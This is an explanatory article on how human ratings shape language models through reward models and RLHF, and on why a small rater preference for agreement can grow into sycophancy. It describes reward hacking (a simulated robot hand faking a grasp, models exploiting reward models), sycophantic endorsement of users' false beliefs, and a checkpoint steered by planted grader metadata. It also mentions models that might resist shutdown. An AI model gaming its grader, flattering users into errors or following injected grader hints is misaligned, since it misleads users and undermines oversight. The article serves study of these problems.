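# Whether models trained on human approval become controllable by the people who rate them

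## How human ratings train a model, and what control by raters would mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI model to produce answers that people, or a model of people's choices, rate highly. A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. This teaches it grammar, facts and many styles of writing, but it is not yet a useful assistant, because it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers then collect ratings of its answers and use them to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely.

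The people who rate a model's outputs have some influence over how it behaves, but how much is disputed. On one view, a model trained on approval ends up serving the people who rate it. On another, raters are one influence among several, and a model can learn to win their approval without doing what they want. It is hard to judge between these views without knowing how ratings are used in training.

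### From a choice to a score

In the standard setup, a rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Other formats in use include yes/no verdicts, rankings of several answers and free-text comments (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025, *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

People cannot rate every answer a model writes during training. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that takes any prompt and answer and returns a number, the score. They fit it so that differences between scores predict the raters' choices. The usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

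P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B. If the scores are equal, the formula gives one half. If raters prefer A by 3 to 1, the left side is 0.75 and rA − rB = ln 3, about 1.1. A 9-to-1 preference gives ln 9, about 2.2. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

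Fitting the reward model discards information about which raters preferred which answer. A 3-to-1 preference for A over B can arise because every rater wavers but picks A three times in four, or because three quarters of the raters firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. Both cases produce the same score difference of 1.1, because the model gives each answer one score for the whole pool. It also scores answers unlike any the raters have seen, and those scores are extrapolations.

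Laboratories now train reward models in different ways. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model, describes a reward model trained on sets of several answers, each with a score from 1 to 5. The model learns to predict those scores, and the probability it gives to a 5 is used as the reward in training. Scores were noisier for answers later in the list, so Microsoft AI runs the reward model once per answer, rotating the order so that each answer comes first once. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes NVIDIA's reward model, which can judge answers against written principles. It was trained on a public preference dataset called HelpSteer3, votes from the chatbot-comparison site LMArena, and newly collected human preferences.

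### From a score to a changed model

Once the reward model exists, the raters can go home. The model in training writes a batch of answers to each prompt (16 in NVIDIA's recipe, up to 128 in Microsoft's), and the reward model or another grader scores them. Training then raises the probability of answers that scored above the batch average and lowers the probability of those below it. Repeated over many prompts, this moves the model toward high scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the standard objective as a quantity to maximize:

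expected reward − (1/β) × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. Training on this term alone would push the model toward whichever answer scored highest, even if it scored high only because of an error in the reward model. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is the model as it was before this training. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently two models spread their probability over possible answers. It is zero when the two models match exactly, and it grows as the trained model favors answers that the starting model rarely gave. The number β sets the balance between the two terms, with a larger β weakening the penalty. Shapira and colleagues treat β as a measure of optimization pressure, meaning how strongly training pushes toward high scores.

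In the idealized case the objective has an exact solution. The trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(β × score). Take the 3-to-1 preference again and suppose A and B are the only two answers:

| Optimization pressure β | Chance of A, if it started at 50% | Chance of A, if it started at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 1% |
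| 1 | 75% | 3% |
| 2 | 90% | 8% |
| 4 | 99% | 45% |

In the middle column, at a pressure of 1, the model's answers split the same way the raters do. At higher pressures the model becomes more one-sided than the raters, and at 4 it almost never gives the view held by the dissenting quarter. The same arithmetic explains why sycophancy grows in training when raters slightly prefer agreement. The right-hand column shows how the starting model affects the outcome. An answer it almost never gave stays uncommon under moderate pressure, however much raters like it, and an answer with zero probability stays at zero, because ratings reweight what the model can already do.

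Developers differ in how tightly they hold a model to its starting point. The training objective in the MAI-Thinking-1 report has no KL penalty to keep the model close to that point. It uses clipping, which limits how much the objective can improve from shifting a word's probability in one round of updates. The shift is measured from the recent version of the model that wrote the answers, so small changes can add up to a large one over the thousands of steps in such a run.

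A reward model can also affect which answers a system returns without changing any weights. In best-of-N selection, the system draws N answers from the starting model and returns the one with the highest score. If half the starting model's answers are of a kind that always outscores the rest, picking the best of four returns that kind about 94 percent of the time.

### Who the raters are

Most ratings come from paid workers. Developers usually buy the ratings through companies that recruit and manage these workers, and a serious effort costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, according to Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert counts data collection among the most opaque parts of the process, because as of 2026 no open model had been released with its full set of human preference data. Outsiders therefore cannot check which raters' choices shaped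 a model, even when they can download its weights.

Developers also choose their raters. According to Lodoen and Orchard, OpenAI screened raters for its GPT-3 models by how well they agreed with one another, and reached an agreement rate of 76 percent. Anthropic selected raters for writing skill, and they agreed 63 percent of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so at 63 percent the reward model has a lot of disagreement to average over.

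Experts more often write tasks and criteria than choose between chat answers. Microsoft, for instance, uses expert-written prompts with complicated constraints to train models to follow instructions. Ordinary users also act as raters, though each plays a small part among a great many. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better. Lodoen and Orchard presume that these choices are used to train a later reward model. Anthropic states in its transparency notes for Claude Sonnet 5.5 that the training mix may include user data from feedback or bug reports.

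The last group of raters consists of AI judges, which are language models prompted to score answers, typically against a rubric (a list of written criteria). Microsoft AI values these judges for speed, because a developer can reword a prompt and change what the training rewards the same day, without collecting new data.

### How much of the training still rests on human ratings

In 2022 the whole process was a single sequence of demonstrations, a reward model and reinforcement learning. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces what followed. By 2024 open recipes had added rewards from automatic checks. In 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek made large-scale training on reasoning problems central to the process with its R1 model, and by 2026 developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026)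 sorts the resulting rewards into human feedback, verifiable rewards (such as whether code passes its tests or an answer matches the known solution) and rubrics scored by AI judges. According to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), training with the last two kinds is now a standard stage.

The MAI-Thinking-1 report gives figures that help show how much of a model's training draws on human ratings. Microsoft trained one specialist for science, mathematics and competitive coding, one for agentic work such as fixing software with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness and safety specialist is the only one for which the report describes a reward model trained on human preferences. When Microsoft merged the specialists, examples from that model made up 33 percent of the samples but 2 percent of the tokens, the word-pieces a model reads and writes.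 Science and coding examples made up 89 percent of the tokens because their worked reasoning is long. Microsoft then adjusted the merged model with a short final round of reinforcement learning based on the helpfulness and safety recipe.

NVIDIA's figures are roughly similar. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that a specialist model trained mainly by RLHF was the teacher for 20 percent of the prompts in the first merging stage and 30 percent in the second, which aimed partly at chat quality. The other teachers learned mostly from automatic checks and AI judges. An earlier stage mixed human-preference rewards with automatic ones, but the paper does not give the proportions.

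These percentages all include more than human ratings, and for Microsoft a third is probably too high an estimate of the ratings' weight. In the helpfulness and safety training, rewards also come from AI judges and automatic checks, which often take priority over the reward model. For some prompts, the reward model's score counts only when the candidate answers tie on a more important criterion. An answer that breaks Microsoft's written safety policy gets the minimum reward regardless of its other qualities. Microsoft adopted this rule because, in an audit, 87.8 percent of the answers that violated the policy had received 3 or more from the reward model. If training had relied only on the preferences the reward model learned from raters, it would have done little to discourage many of those answers.

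So in a 2026 model, raters mainly influence tone, helpfulness and what the model does when no answer key exists. They have much less influence on how it proves a theorem or repairs a program. Shapira and colleagues distinguish automatic checks that reward the wrong thing because someone specified them badly from learned rewards whose biases reflect the preferences of the people who gave the feedback.

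### Sycophancy, reward hacking and reward-seeking

Three kinds of behavior come up whenever people argue that approval training has gone wrong, and writers often run them together.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising a user when correction or disagreement is called for. Shapira and colleagues measure it more narrowly, as the rate at which a model endorses a false belief that the user's message states or implies. For example, a user who asks why so-called experts lie about climate change implies that the experts are lying.

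Reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, is a current problem for RLHF. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable models increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model is smaller than the model being trained. NVIDIA responded by building a bigger reward model from Ultra itself. Microsoft saw a milder form when rubric-based AI feedback made answers longer and more heavily styled, so it began penalizing answers outside a normal range of lengths.

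Reward-seeking is when a model adjusts its behavior to what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever assigns the score. This definition follows *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). "Believes" here means that the model carries information about the grader and that changing this information changes what the model does.

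Any of the three can occur without the other two:

- *Sycophancy alone.* Imagine a model trained purely to imitate transcripts in which shop assistants never contradict a customer. It tells a user that a wrong sum is right. No one ever scored it, so it has no score to hack and no grader to please.
- *Reward hacking alone.* In an OpenAI experiment that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, recounted in a 2023 newsletter, a person watched a simulated robot hand and approved when it grasped a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the observer, so that it only looked like a grasp. It flattered nobody's opinion and had no notion that an observer existed.
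- *Reward-seeking alone.* A model infers that its grader compares answers with a key, and for that reason it corrects a user who insists that seven times eight is 54. The designers wanted exactly this answer. The motive is the only thing amiss, and it would matter on the day the model inferred a different grader.

Sycophancy, reward-seeking and reward hacking can coincide, as when a model works out that its raters enjoy agreement and provides it against its designers' wishes. But they differ in whom the model tries to satisfy. A sycophantic model tries to please the user it is talking to, who may never have rated anything. A reward-seeking model tries to score well with a grader, real or imagined. A model that hacks a human rater gets full marks from that rater while escaping the rater's control.

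### Three meanings of "controllable"

"Control" is also a vague word. Raters exercise training-time control through ratings that change the model's weights. If a rater pool dislikes long answers, the finished model will give everyone short ones, including people who would have liked more detail. This control is broad but slow, because a rater who changes their mind after training can't change the model until the next round.

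Run-time steering means controlling a finished model by showing it whose approval is at stake or what that person wants. It requires access only to the text the model reads, not to its training. Højmark and colleagues asked a late training checkpoint of a model for a random odd number, in a prompt that also contained what looked like a stray block of metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4, so whoever wrote the metadata had more control over the answer than the user did. The checkpoint came from training aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. The example therefore shows how a model can respond to graders in general, but it is not evidence that human approval in particular has this effect.

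Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let the people responsible for it correct, retrain or stop it. A model could answer exactly to its raters' taste and still resist being shut down, in which case the raters would have had training-time control but the model would not be corrigible. A model could also ignore every hint about what a grader likes and still accept retraining. Some designs, known as approval-directed agents, try to get corrigibility from approval itself, but the objective above does not guarantee it. That objective rewards answers that score well, and readiness to be corrected counts only if someone includes it in what gets scored.

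### The claim in two strengths

The strong form of the claim is that approval training always makes a model serve its raters. The Center for AI Safety came close to this in the same 2023 newsletter, writing that RLHF trains models to earn the approval of "whoever happens to give feedback". That is a fair description of what the training rewards, but it doesn't reliably predict what the trained model will do for those people. In the newsletter's own example, the robot hand earned approval without moving the ball. "Always" is too strong, because the reward model can predict the raters' judgments wrongly, the starting model limits what raters can get, and other graders supply most of the signal on many tasks.

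The weak form holds that approval training makes a model serve its raters under certain conditions. It is harder to refute, but useful only if those conditions are specified. Judging from the training pipeline, raters probably have to be able to tell a good answer from one that merely looks good, their choices have to still be reflected in the score after averaging, and that score has to have a real effect on training alongside the automatic checks and written rules. An experiment can test the weak form by replacing one group of raters with another that wants something different, while keeping the starting model, prompts and training method fixed. If the weak form is right, the trained model's behavior should move toward what the new group wants.

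## How a small preference for agreement grows in training

The best-known early evidence that raters reward agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on four tasks. All five had been trained on human feedback. The assistants praised a poem, argument or math solution more when the user claimed to like it and less when the user claimed to dislike it. They often backed down from a correct answer when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet if asked.

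To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons. GPT-4 described each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, other things equal. No single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

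Raters reward both agreement and truth, so optimizing for their approval can make a model more or less deferential to users, and Sharma and colleagues found both effects. They used the reward model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 answers. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answers agreed less often with users' wrong suggestions and repeated fewer of their errors. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model more often biased its feedback toward users' opinions and repeated their errors.

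A separate test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a polished answer endorsing the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95 percent of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the endorsement usually scored lower, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45 percent of the time. Each endorsement was the best of 4,096 attempts, so the test measures how well raters and reward models judge persuasive falsehoods rather than typical ones.

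### The condition for growth

A preference of a few percentage points is small. Shapira and colleagues worked out an exact answer to whether training magnifies it in the idealized case.

Take one prompt in which the user states something false, and sort the starting model's possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. Each answer's weight in training is exp(β × score), so agreement gains if agreeing answers carry more weight than the average answer. Counting agreement as 1 and correction as 0, the result is:

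change in agreement = Cov(agreement, exp(β × score)) / average of exp(β × score)

Cov is the covariance, computed over the starting model's own answers. It is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Because the average weight is always positive, agreement rises exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that answers that agree more tend to have higher weights.

Since an answer either agrees or doesn't, the formula can be split into parts. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree, m₁ the average weight of agreeing answers and m₀ the average weight of correcting ones:

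change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / average weight

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 40 percent of the time, and raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 60 percent of the time. Suppose all agreeing answers get the same score, and all corrections get the same score. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, agreeing answers score ln(60/40), or about 0.41, more than corrections. If corrections score zero, then at a pressure of 1 their weight is m₀ = 1 and the weight of agreeing answers is m₁ = 1.5. The average weight is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.2. Agreement therefore rises by 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 / 1.2 = 0.10, from 40 to 50 percent.

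| Optimization pressure β | Raters split 60–40, model starts at 40% | Raters split 56–44, model starts at 40% | Raters split 60–40, model starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 46% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 52% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 84% | 69% | 7% |

At a pressure of 5, the model agrees with the false belief far more often than the raters did. Even a 56–44 split, which corresponds to the largest effect of any single feature in the hh-rlhf data, raises agreement from 40 to 69 percent.

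In the last column, the starting model is sure of its answer. With p at 1 percent, the factor p × (1 − p) is about 0.01, compared with 0.24 for a model at 40 percent, so how often the model agrees changes little. The same is true of a model that already agrees 99 percent of the time. The damage therefore occurs mainly on questions where the starting model is unsure.

### From raters' choices to scores

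The same reward model can raise agreement under weak training pressure and lower it under strong pressure. The weight exp(β × score) grows steeply with the score, so when the pressure β is high, a few very high-scoring answers can determine the outcome. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, nine in ten corrections score 0, and one in ten scores 5. The average correction scores 0.5, half as much as an agreeing answer. At a pressure of 0.1, agreement rises from 40 to 41 percent. At a pressure of 1, it falls to about 10 percent because the few excellent corrections outweigh all the other answers.

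The condition is simpler under weak pressure. When β is small, exp(β × score) is close to 1 + β × score, so only the covariance with the score itself matters. If every answer either agrees with the user or corrects them, this covariance is positive when agreeing answers have the higher average score. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between the two averages the mean reward gap. It is the reward model's agreement tilt, meaning how much higher it scores answers that agree with a mistaken user than answers that correct the user, on average.

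The tilt comes from comparisons between one agreeing answer and one correcting answer. For each such mixed pair, the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer are ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that they choose it. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average of these log-odds over mixed pairs, with both answers drawn from the starting model. Bradley-Terry sets the difference between the two answers' scores equal to these log-odds, so the bias statistic equals the agreement tilt if the raters' choices fit that formula and the reward model has learned them perfectly. In the 60–40 example, both are 0.41.

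Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still get a lower average score than corrections, because a heavy defeat lowers the average log-odds much more than a narrow win raises it. A 60–40 win adds 0.41, and a 1–99 loss subtracts 4.6. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat any correction 60 percent of the time, while the rest are so fawning that raters choose them only 1 percent of the time. Agreeing answers still win 54 percent of their comparisons with corrections, but their average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09. The reward model therefore scores agreement slightly below correction on average, and very weak training reduces agreement.

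A negative tilt protects against agreement only while the pressure stays low. At a pressure of 1 in the same example, training has almost eliminated the fawning answers, but ordinary agreeing answers have become more common, and total agreement has risen from 40 to 47 percent.

Raters' choices may also fit no single set of scores, for instance if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The reward model can then only approximate those choices. Shapira and colleagues prove that the tilt is at least the bias statistic minus ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error on mixed pairs and all the probabilities involved lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 10 and 90 percent and the average error is 2 percentage points, the subtracted term is 0.22, and a 60–40 preference for agreement still produces a tilt. With an error of 4 points, the term is 0.44 and a tilt is no longer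 guaranteed. In one of the paper's examples, which has four possible answers, the raters' bias favors agreement (0.32) but the fitted reward model tilts slightly the other way (−0.07).

### Measured tilts and a test of the prediction

To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. They then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. This share was similar for reward models from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

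These reward models favored the correction on most prompts. The 30 to 40 percent figure is uncertain, because the two sets of instructions produced different styles as well as different verdicts. The agreeing model was instructed not to admit that the user might be wrong, so a reward model that gives higher scores to confident prose would favor its answers for that reason alone. Some prompts also contain no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user guesses that the assistant's favorite color is blue.

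The test of the theory's main prediction is stronger. The researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt, generated new answers with a different model, and used the reward model to pick the best of N. As N grew, the chosen answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive tilt and less often on prompts with a negative tilt, as the theory predicted. The researchers used the same reward model to measure the tilt and select the answers, so the experiment shows that the tilt carries over to another model's answers, but not how much of it came from raters.

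Best-of-N follows a similar rule to training, but it depends only on how answers rank, so a small preference can have as much effect as a large one. The change in agreement equals N × Cov(agreement, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. In the 60–40 example, picking the best of four returns an agreeing answer 87 percent of the time, and it would do the same if raters had split 51–49. The effect is weaker in practice because the scores of agreeing and disagreeing answers overlap.

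Shapira and colleagues also compared a public model before and after reinforcement learning and found more sycophancy afterward. This fits the theory, but one pair of models cannot show that a preference for agreement caused the increase.

The theorems assume an unlimited supply of comparisons, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and training that reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective. No laboratory meets these conditions, and Microsoft AI's recipe has no KL penalty. The formulas are therefore best read as predictions of direction, and the percentages in the table as illustrations of the mechanism, not forecasts for a real model.

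### How much agreement was there already?

The theory describes how training changes a starting model, and starting models are not neutral. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 at the start of its reinforcement learning. Several studies from the second half of 2026 measured sycophancy at every stage of training in open models, where developers release the intermediate versions.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against raters being the main cause of sycophancy. The study measured sycophancy in three model families, using three tests. Most of the final level was already present after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers. Training on preferences then raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. In one family, the largest rise in agreement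 with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came in a last stage that rewarded answers for passing automatic checks.

These models are small, from 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, and their example answers came partly from larger models that had been through preference training, so they may have picked up raters' tastes indirectly in the imitation stage. It is also hard to use the results to clear human raters, because little of the preference data for two of the three families seems to have come from human choices. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI judge picked the preferred answers for Tülu 3 and about half of them for OLMo 3. In most of the rest of OLMo 3's data, the preferred answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model.

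Blank and colleagues also found a much bigger effect when they counted how often OLMo 3 dropped a correct answer after a user challenged it. The rate rose from 12 percent after supervised fine-tuning to 32 percent after preference training. On Yang and colleagues' test of pushback, preference training added only 3.3 points to a rate already above 60 percent. Their rebuttals escalated over four levels, which may have left less room for an increase. The size of the effect evidently depends a good deal on how researchers measure sycophancy.

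The OLMo 3 preference data contained no examples of caving in to a user, and only 4 percent of it had more than one turn of conversation. But the large model that supplied the preferred answers was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small model that supplied the rejected ones. When the researchers swapped the labels so that training favored the small model's answers, the trained model's sycophancy rate fell to 0.6 percent. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of models, the ratio between the pair's sycophancy rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in how sycophantic the trained model became. Training apparently picked up a general difference between the two models, including habits that no individual answer displayed. A model can therefore learn to favor agreement even when no rater prefers it, and a developer who inspects the comparisons one at a time will not find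 this bias.

Distinguishing two behaviors resolves part of the disagreement about the origins of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. Before any fine-tuning, every model already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, but dropping a stated answer because the user objected was mostly absent. This second behavior appeared in every fine-tuned version, including those trained only to imitate example answers.

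The study also shows that a model's confidence in its answer is only limited reassurance. Models rarely changed firmly held answers when a user suggested a wrong option along with the question. But when the user made the same suggestion after the model had answered, most fine-tuned models gave up firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones, and one family gave up all of its firmest answers. This is consistent with the formula, because p is the chance that the model agrees after reading the user's words. A model can be nearly certain when asked neutrally but waver once the user objects, which gives training some agreement to amplify.

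Preference training can make a model yield much more on some questions while barely moving the average. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured 741 training checkpoints from 30 model lineages, mainly on moral verdicts that a user then disputed. In most lineages the models already yielded before post-training, which typically moved the average by about 11 percentage points, up or down. A model's answers before any fine-tuning predicted little about which questions the final version would yield on, while its answers just after preference training predicted most of that pattern. This is roughly what would be expected if the tilt is positive on some prompts and negative on others, as in the reward-model measurements above.

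Together, these studies do not refute the amplification mechanism, but they show that it accounts for less sycophancy than Sharma's findings suggested. People outside the laboratories still don't know how much human ratings add to sycophancy in a leading commercial assistant.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If the tilt is known, a developer can subtract it. Shapira and colleagues ask for the smallest change to training that keeps agreement with false beliefs from rising above the starting model's level. The answer is to lower the score of every agreeing answer by a fixed amount λ, on prompts that express a false belief:

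corrected score = score − λ, with λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀))

Among the models that meet the condition, training with this corrected score produces the one closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary training. In the 60–40 example, λ equals the size of the tilt, 0.41, at any pressure. Agreement stays at 40 percent rather than falling to zero because the aim is only to stop its growth. When scores vary within each kind of answer, λ depends on the pressure. Using a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so the paper proposes a single value that holds agreement steady on average.

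Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried something similar in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They used about 400 labeled examples to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activity, to recognize sycophantic answers. Their corrected reward was R − λS, where R is the original score and S is the probe's sycophancy score. They set λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward did across a sample of answers.

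Papadatos and Freedman then had a model comment on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and used each reward to pick the best of up to 32 comments. As the number of candidates grew, the comments picked with the unmodified reward model, UltraRM, followed the user's opinion more closely, while those picked with the penalty followed it less. Contrary to the usual account, selecting with the unmodified score of a second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy even without the penalty. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM's training data, which contained no direct human judgments, may have lacked the human bias, or that the model was too small to learn it. Under either explanation, whether selection increased or reduced sycophancy depended on the reward model, which is consistent with the theory.

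The difficult part of any such scheme is the detector, which has to recognize agreement, while someone or something also has to know that the user is wrong. Papadatos and Freedman noticed that a probe trained only on opinion questions learned to treat all agreement as sycophancy, which would penalize a model for agreeing that the earth is round, so they added examples in which the user was right. But agreement can also be implicit, as when an answer mentions only the facts that support a claim without endorsing it. Strong training against an imperfect detector will favor answers that please the user in ways the detector misses, which would be reward hacking of the penalty itself. Choosing among 32 comments on a poem applies far less pressure than a full training run, so the probe's success there is little evidence that it would work in training. Neither paper measured how much the penalty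 worsens answers in other respects.

Sharma and colleagues tested a simpler correction that needs no detector. In the conversation shown to Claude 2's reward model, they added a line where the user asked for truthful answers. The answers selected with this version were less sycophantic than those selected with the ordinary one, but an idealized judge that always preferred the truth would still have done much better. On the hardest misconceptions, with 4,096 candidates from a model told to be sycophantic, about 25 percent of the answers chosen by the idealized judge were sycophantic, compared with about 75 percent of those chosen with the ordinary reward model.

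### Agreement with whoever writes the prompt

Raters who reward agreement train a model to agree with its users, which does not by itself spread the raters' own opinions. The bias in the theorems is a preference for endorsing whatever stance the prompt expresses, and Shapira and colleagues point out that it can be positive for prompts on opposite sides of the same question. If raters all favor higher taxes but tend to reward answers that support the user, the model they train will tell both supporters and opponents of higher taxes that they are right. The raters have used their control over training to give anyone who can type a prompt a way to steer the model at run time.

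The user may not be a rater or want what the raters want. In the misconception test, Sharma and colleagues deliberately had crowd-workers judge the answers, rather than the users who held the mistaken beliefs. Some crowd-workers still chose the answer that endorsed the mistake.

If raters instead rewarded answers that matched their own beliefs, the trained model would lean toward the raters' views whatever the user thought. This motive is hard to distinguish from a preference for agreeing with the user when people rate replies to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement makes the tilt toward agreement worse. Researchers can separate the two effects in a trained model by changing only the user's stated view. The poem and argument tests did this, and the assistants' comments shifted with that view.

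This is also a poor kind of control for the user. Someone who mentions a wrong total while asking for help with a budget unintentionally pushes the model toward confirming it, against their own interest. The raters may not have wanted this outcome either. As Papadatos and Freedman note, people can prefer the more agreeable answer in individual comparisons without wanting a sycophantic assistant. Training responds to those choices, and the raters never judged the assistant as a whole.

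## How the choice of raters changes what is rewarded

Training amplifies whatever preference for agreement the ratings contain, so it matters where that preference comes from. People in general may prefer answers that take their side, in which case every rater pool would produce a similar bias. But the preference may instead depend on whom a developer recruits, the questions those people see and the instructions they get. The developer could then reduce the bias by changing the pool.

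*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It examines three public datasets, each collected from different people in a different way, and measures how often each dataset's raters preferred the more agreeable answer and whether the user deserved the agreement.

### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

Counting agreement alone would make a good assistant look sycophantic, since users are often right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore gave a language model detailed instructions to act as a two-step grader. It first labels each claim in the user's message by how well the evidence supports it. "The Great Wall of China is visible from space" is invalid, because evidence refutes it. "Turmeric cures arthritis" is unsupported, "Remote work is more productive" is contested, and "My boss yelled at me today"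 is unverifiable. The other three labels are for claims that are valid, partly valid, or matters of faith and values.

In the second step, the grader rates the answer on a seven-point scale from 0, a strong challenge, to 6, an explicit endorsement. The two steps together give a yes-or-no verdict on whether the answer agrees inappropriately. An answer does so if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting, even if it doesn't openly endorse the claim. In one of the paper's examples, a user has read that vaccines cause autism and asks for the mechanism. An answer that calls the science complex and still debated fails because it treats a settled question as open. The grader also records when an answer strongly challenges a true claim.

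Three of the researchers labeled 299 answers, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 275, or 92 percent. It flagged all 131 answers that the majority considered inappropriate agreement. It also flagged 24 answers that the majority had cleared, so it overstates how common inappropriate agreement is. The grader matched the labels on 92 of another 99 answers, which five experts had labeled. In both rounds, the labelers discussed their disagreements before settling the labels, which probably made the labels easier to match than independent first impressions.

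These checks cover the grader's yes-or-no verdict, but the study's main results depend on which of two answers scored higher on the seven-point scale, where the grader is less reliable. The researchers had two other language models grade the same pairs and recorded whether each grader scored the first answer as more agreeable, the second, or neither. Any two graders gave the same result on only 54 to 61 percent of pairs. By all three graders' scores, raters still leaned toward the more agreeable answer in all three datasets. That overall preference therefore looks reliable, but a difference of a few points in a small subset of the data does not.

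### Three rater pools compared

HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues analyzed, comes from crowdworkers who played the user and picked the more helpful answer. In Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, members of the public type their own questions and vote between two answers, usually from different models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a Meta dataset for which 3,603 paid raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among four answers at a time. Several of the people who built Community Alignment also worked on the comparison.

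For each pair, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recorded whether the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the rejected one. The agreeability gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Crowdworkers playing the user | Real users | Paid raters in five countries |
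| Pairs compared | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Agreeability gap** | **+10.6%** | **+8.6%** | **+1.5%** |
| Gap on valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Gap on contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
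| Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Ties explain part of the difference between the pools. With ties excluded, the more agreeable answer won 59 percent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 percent of the time in Community Alignment.

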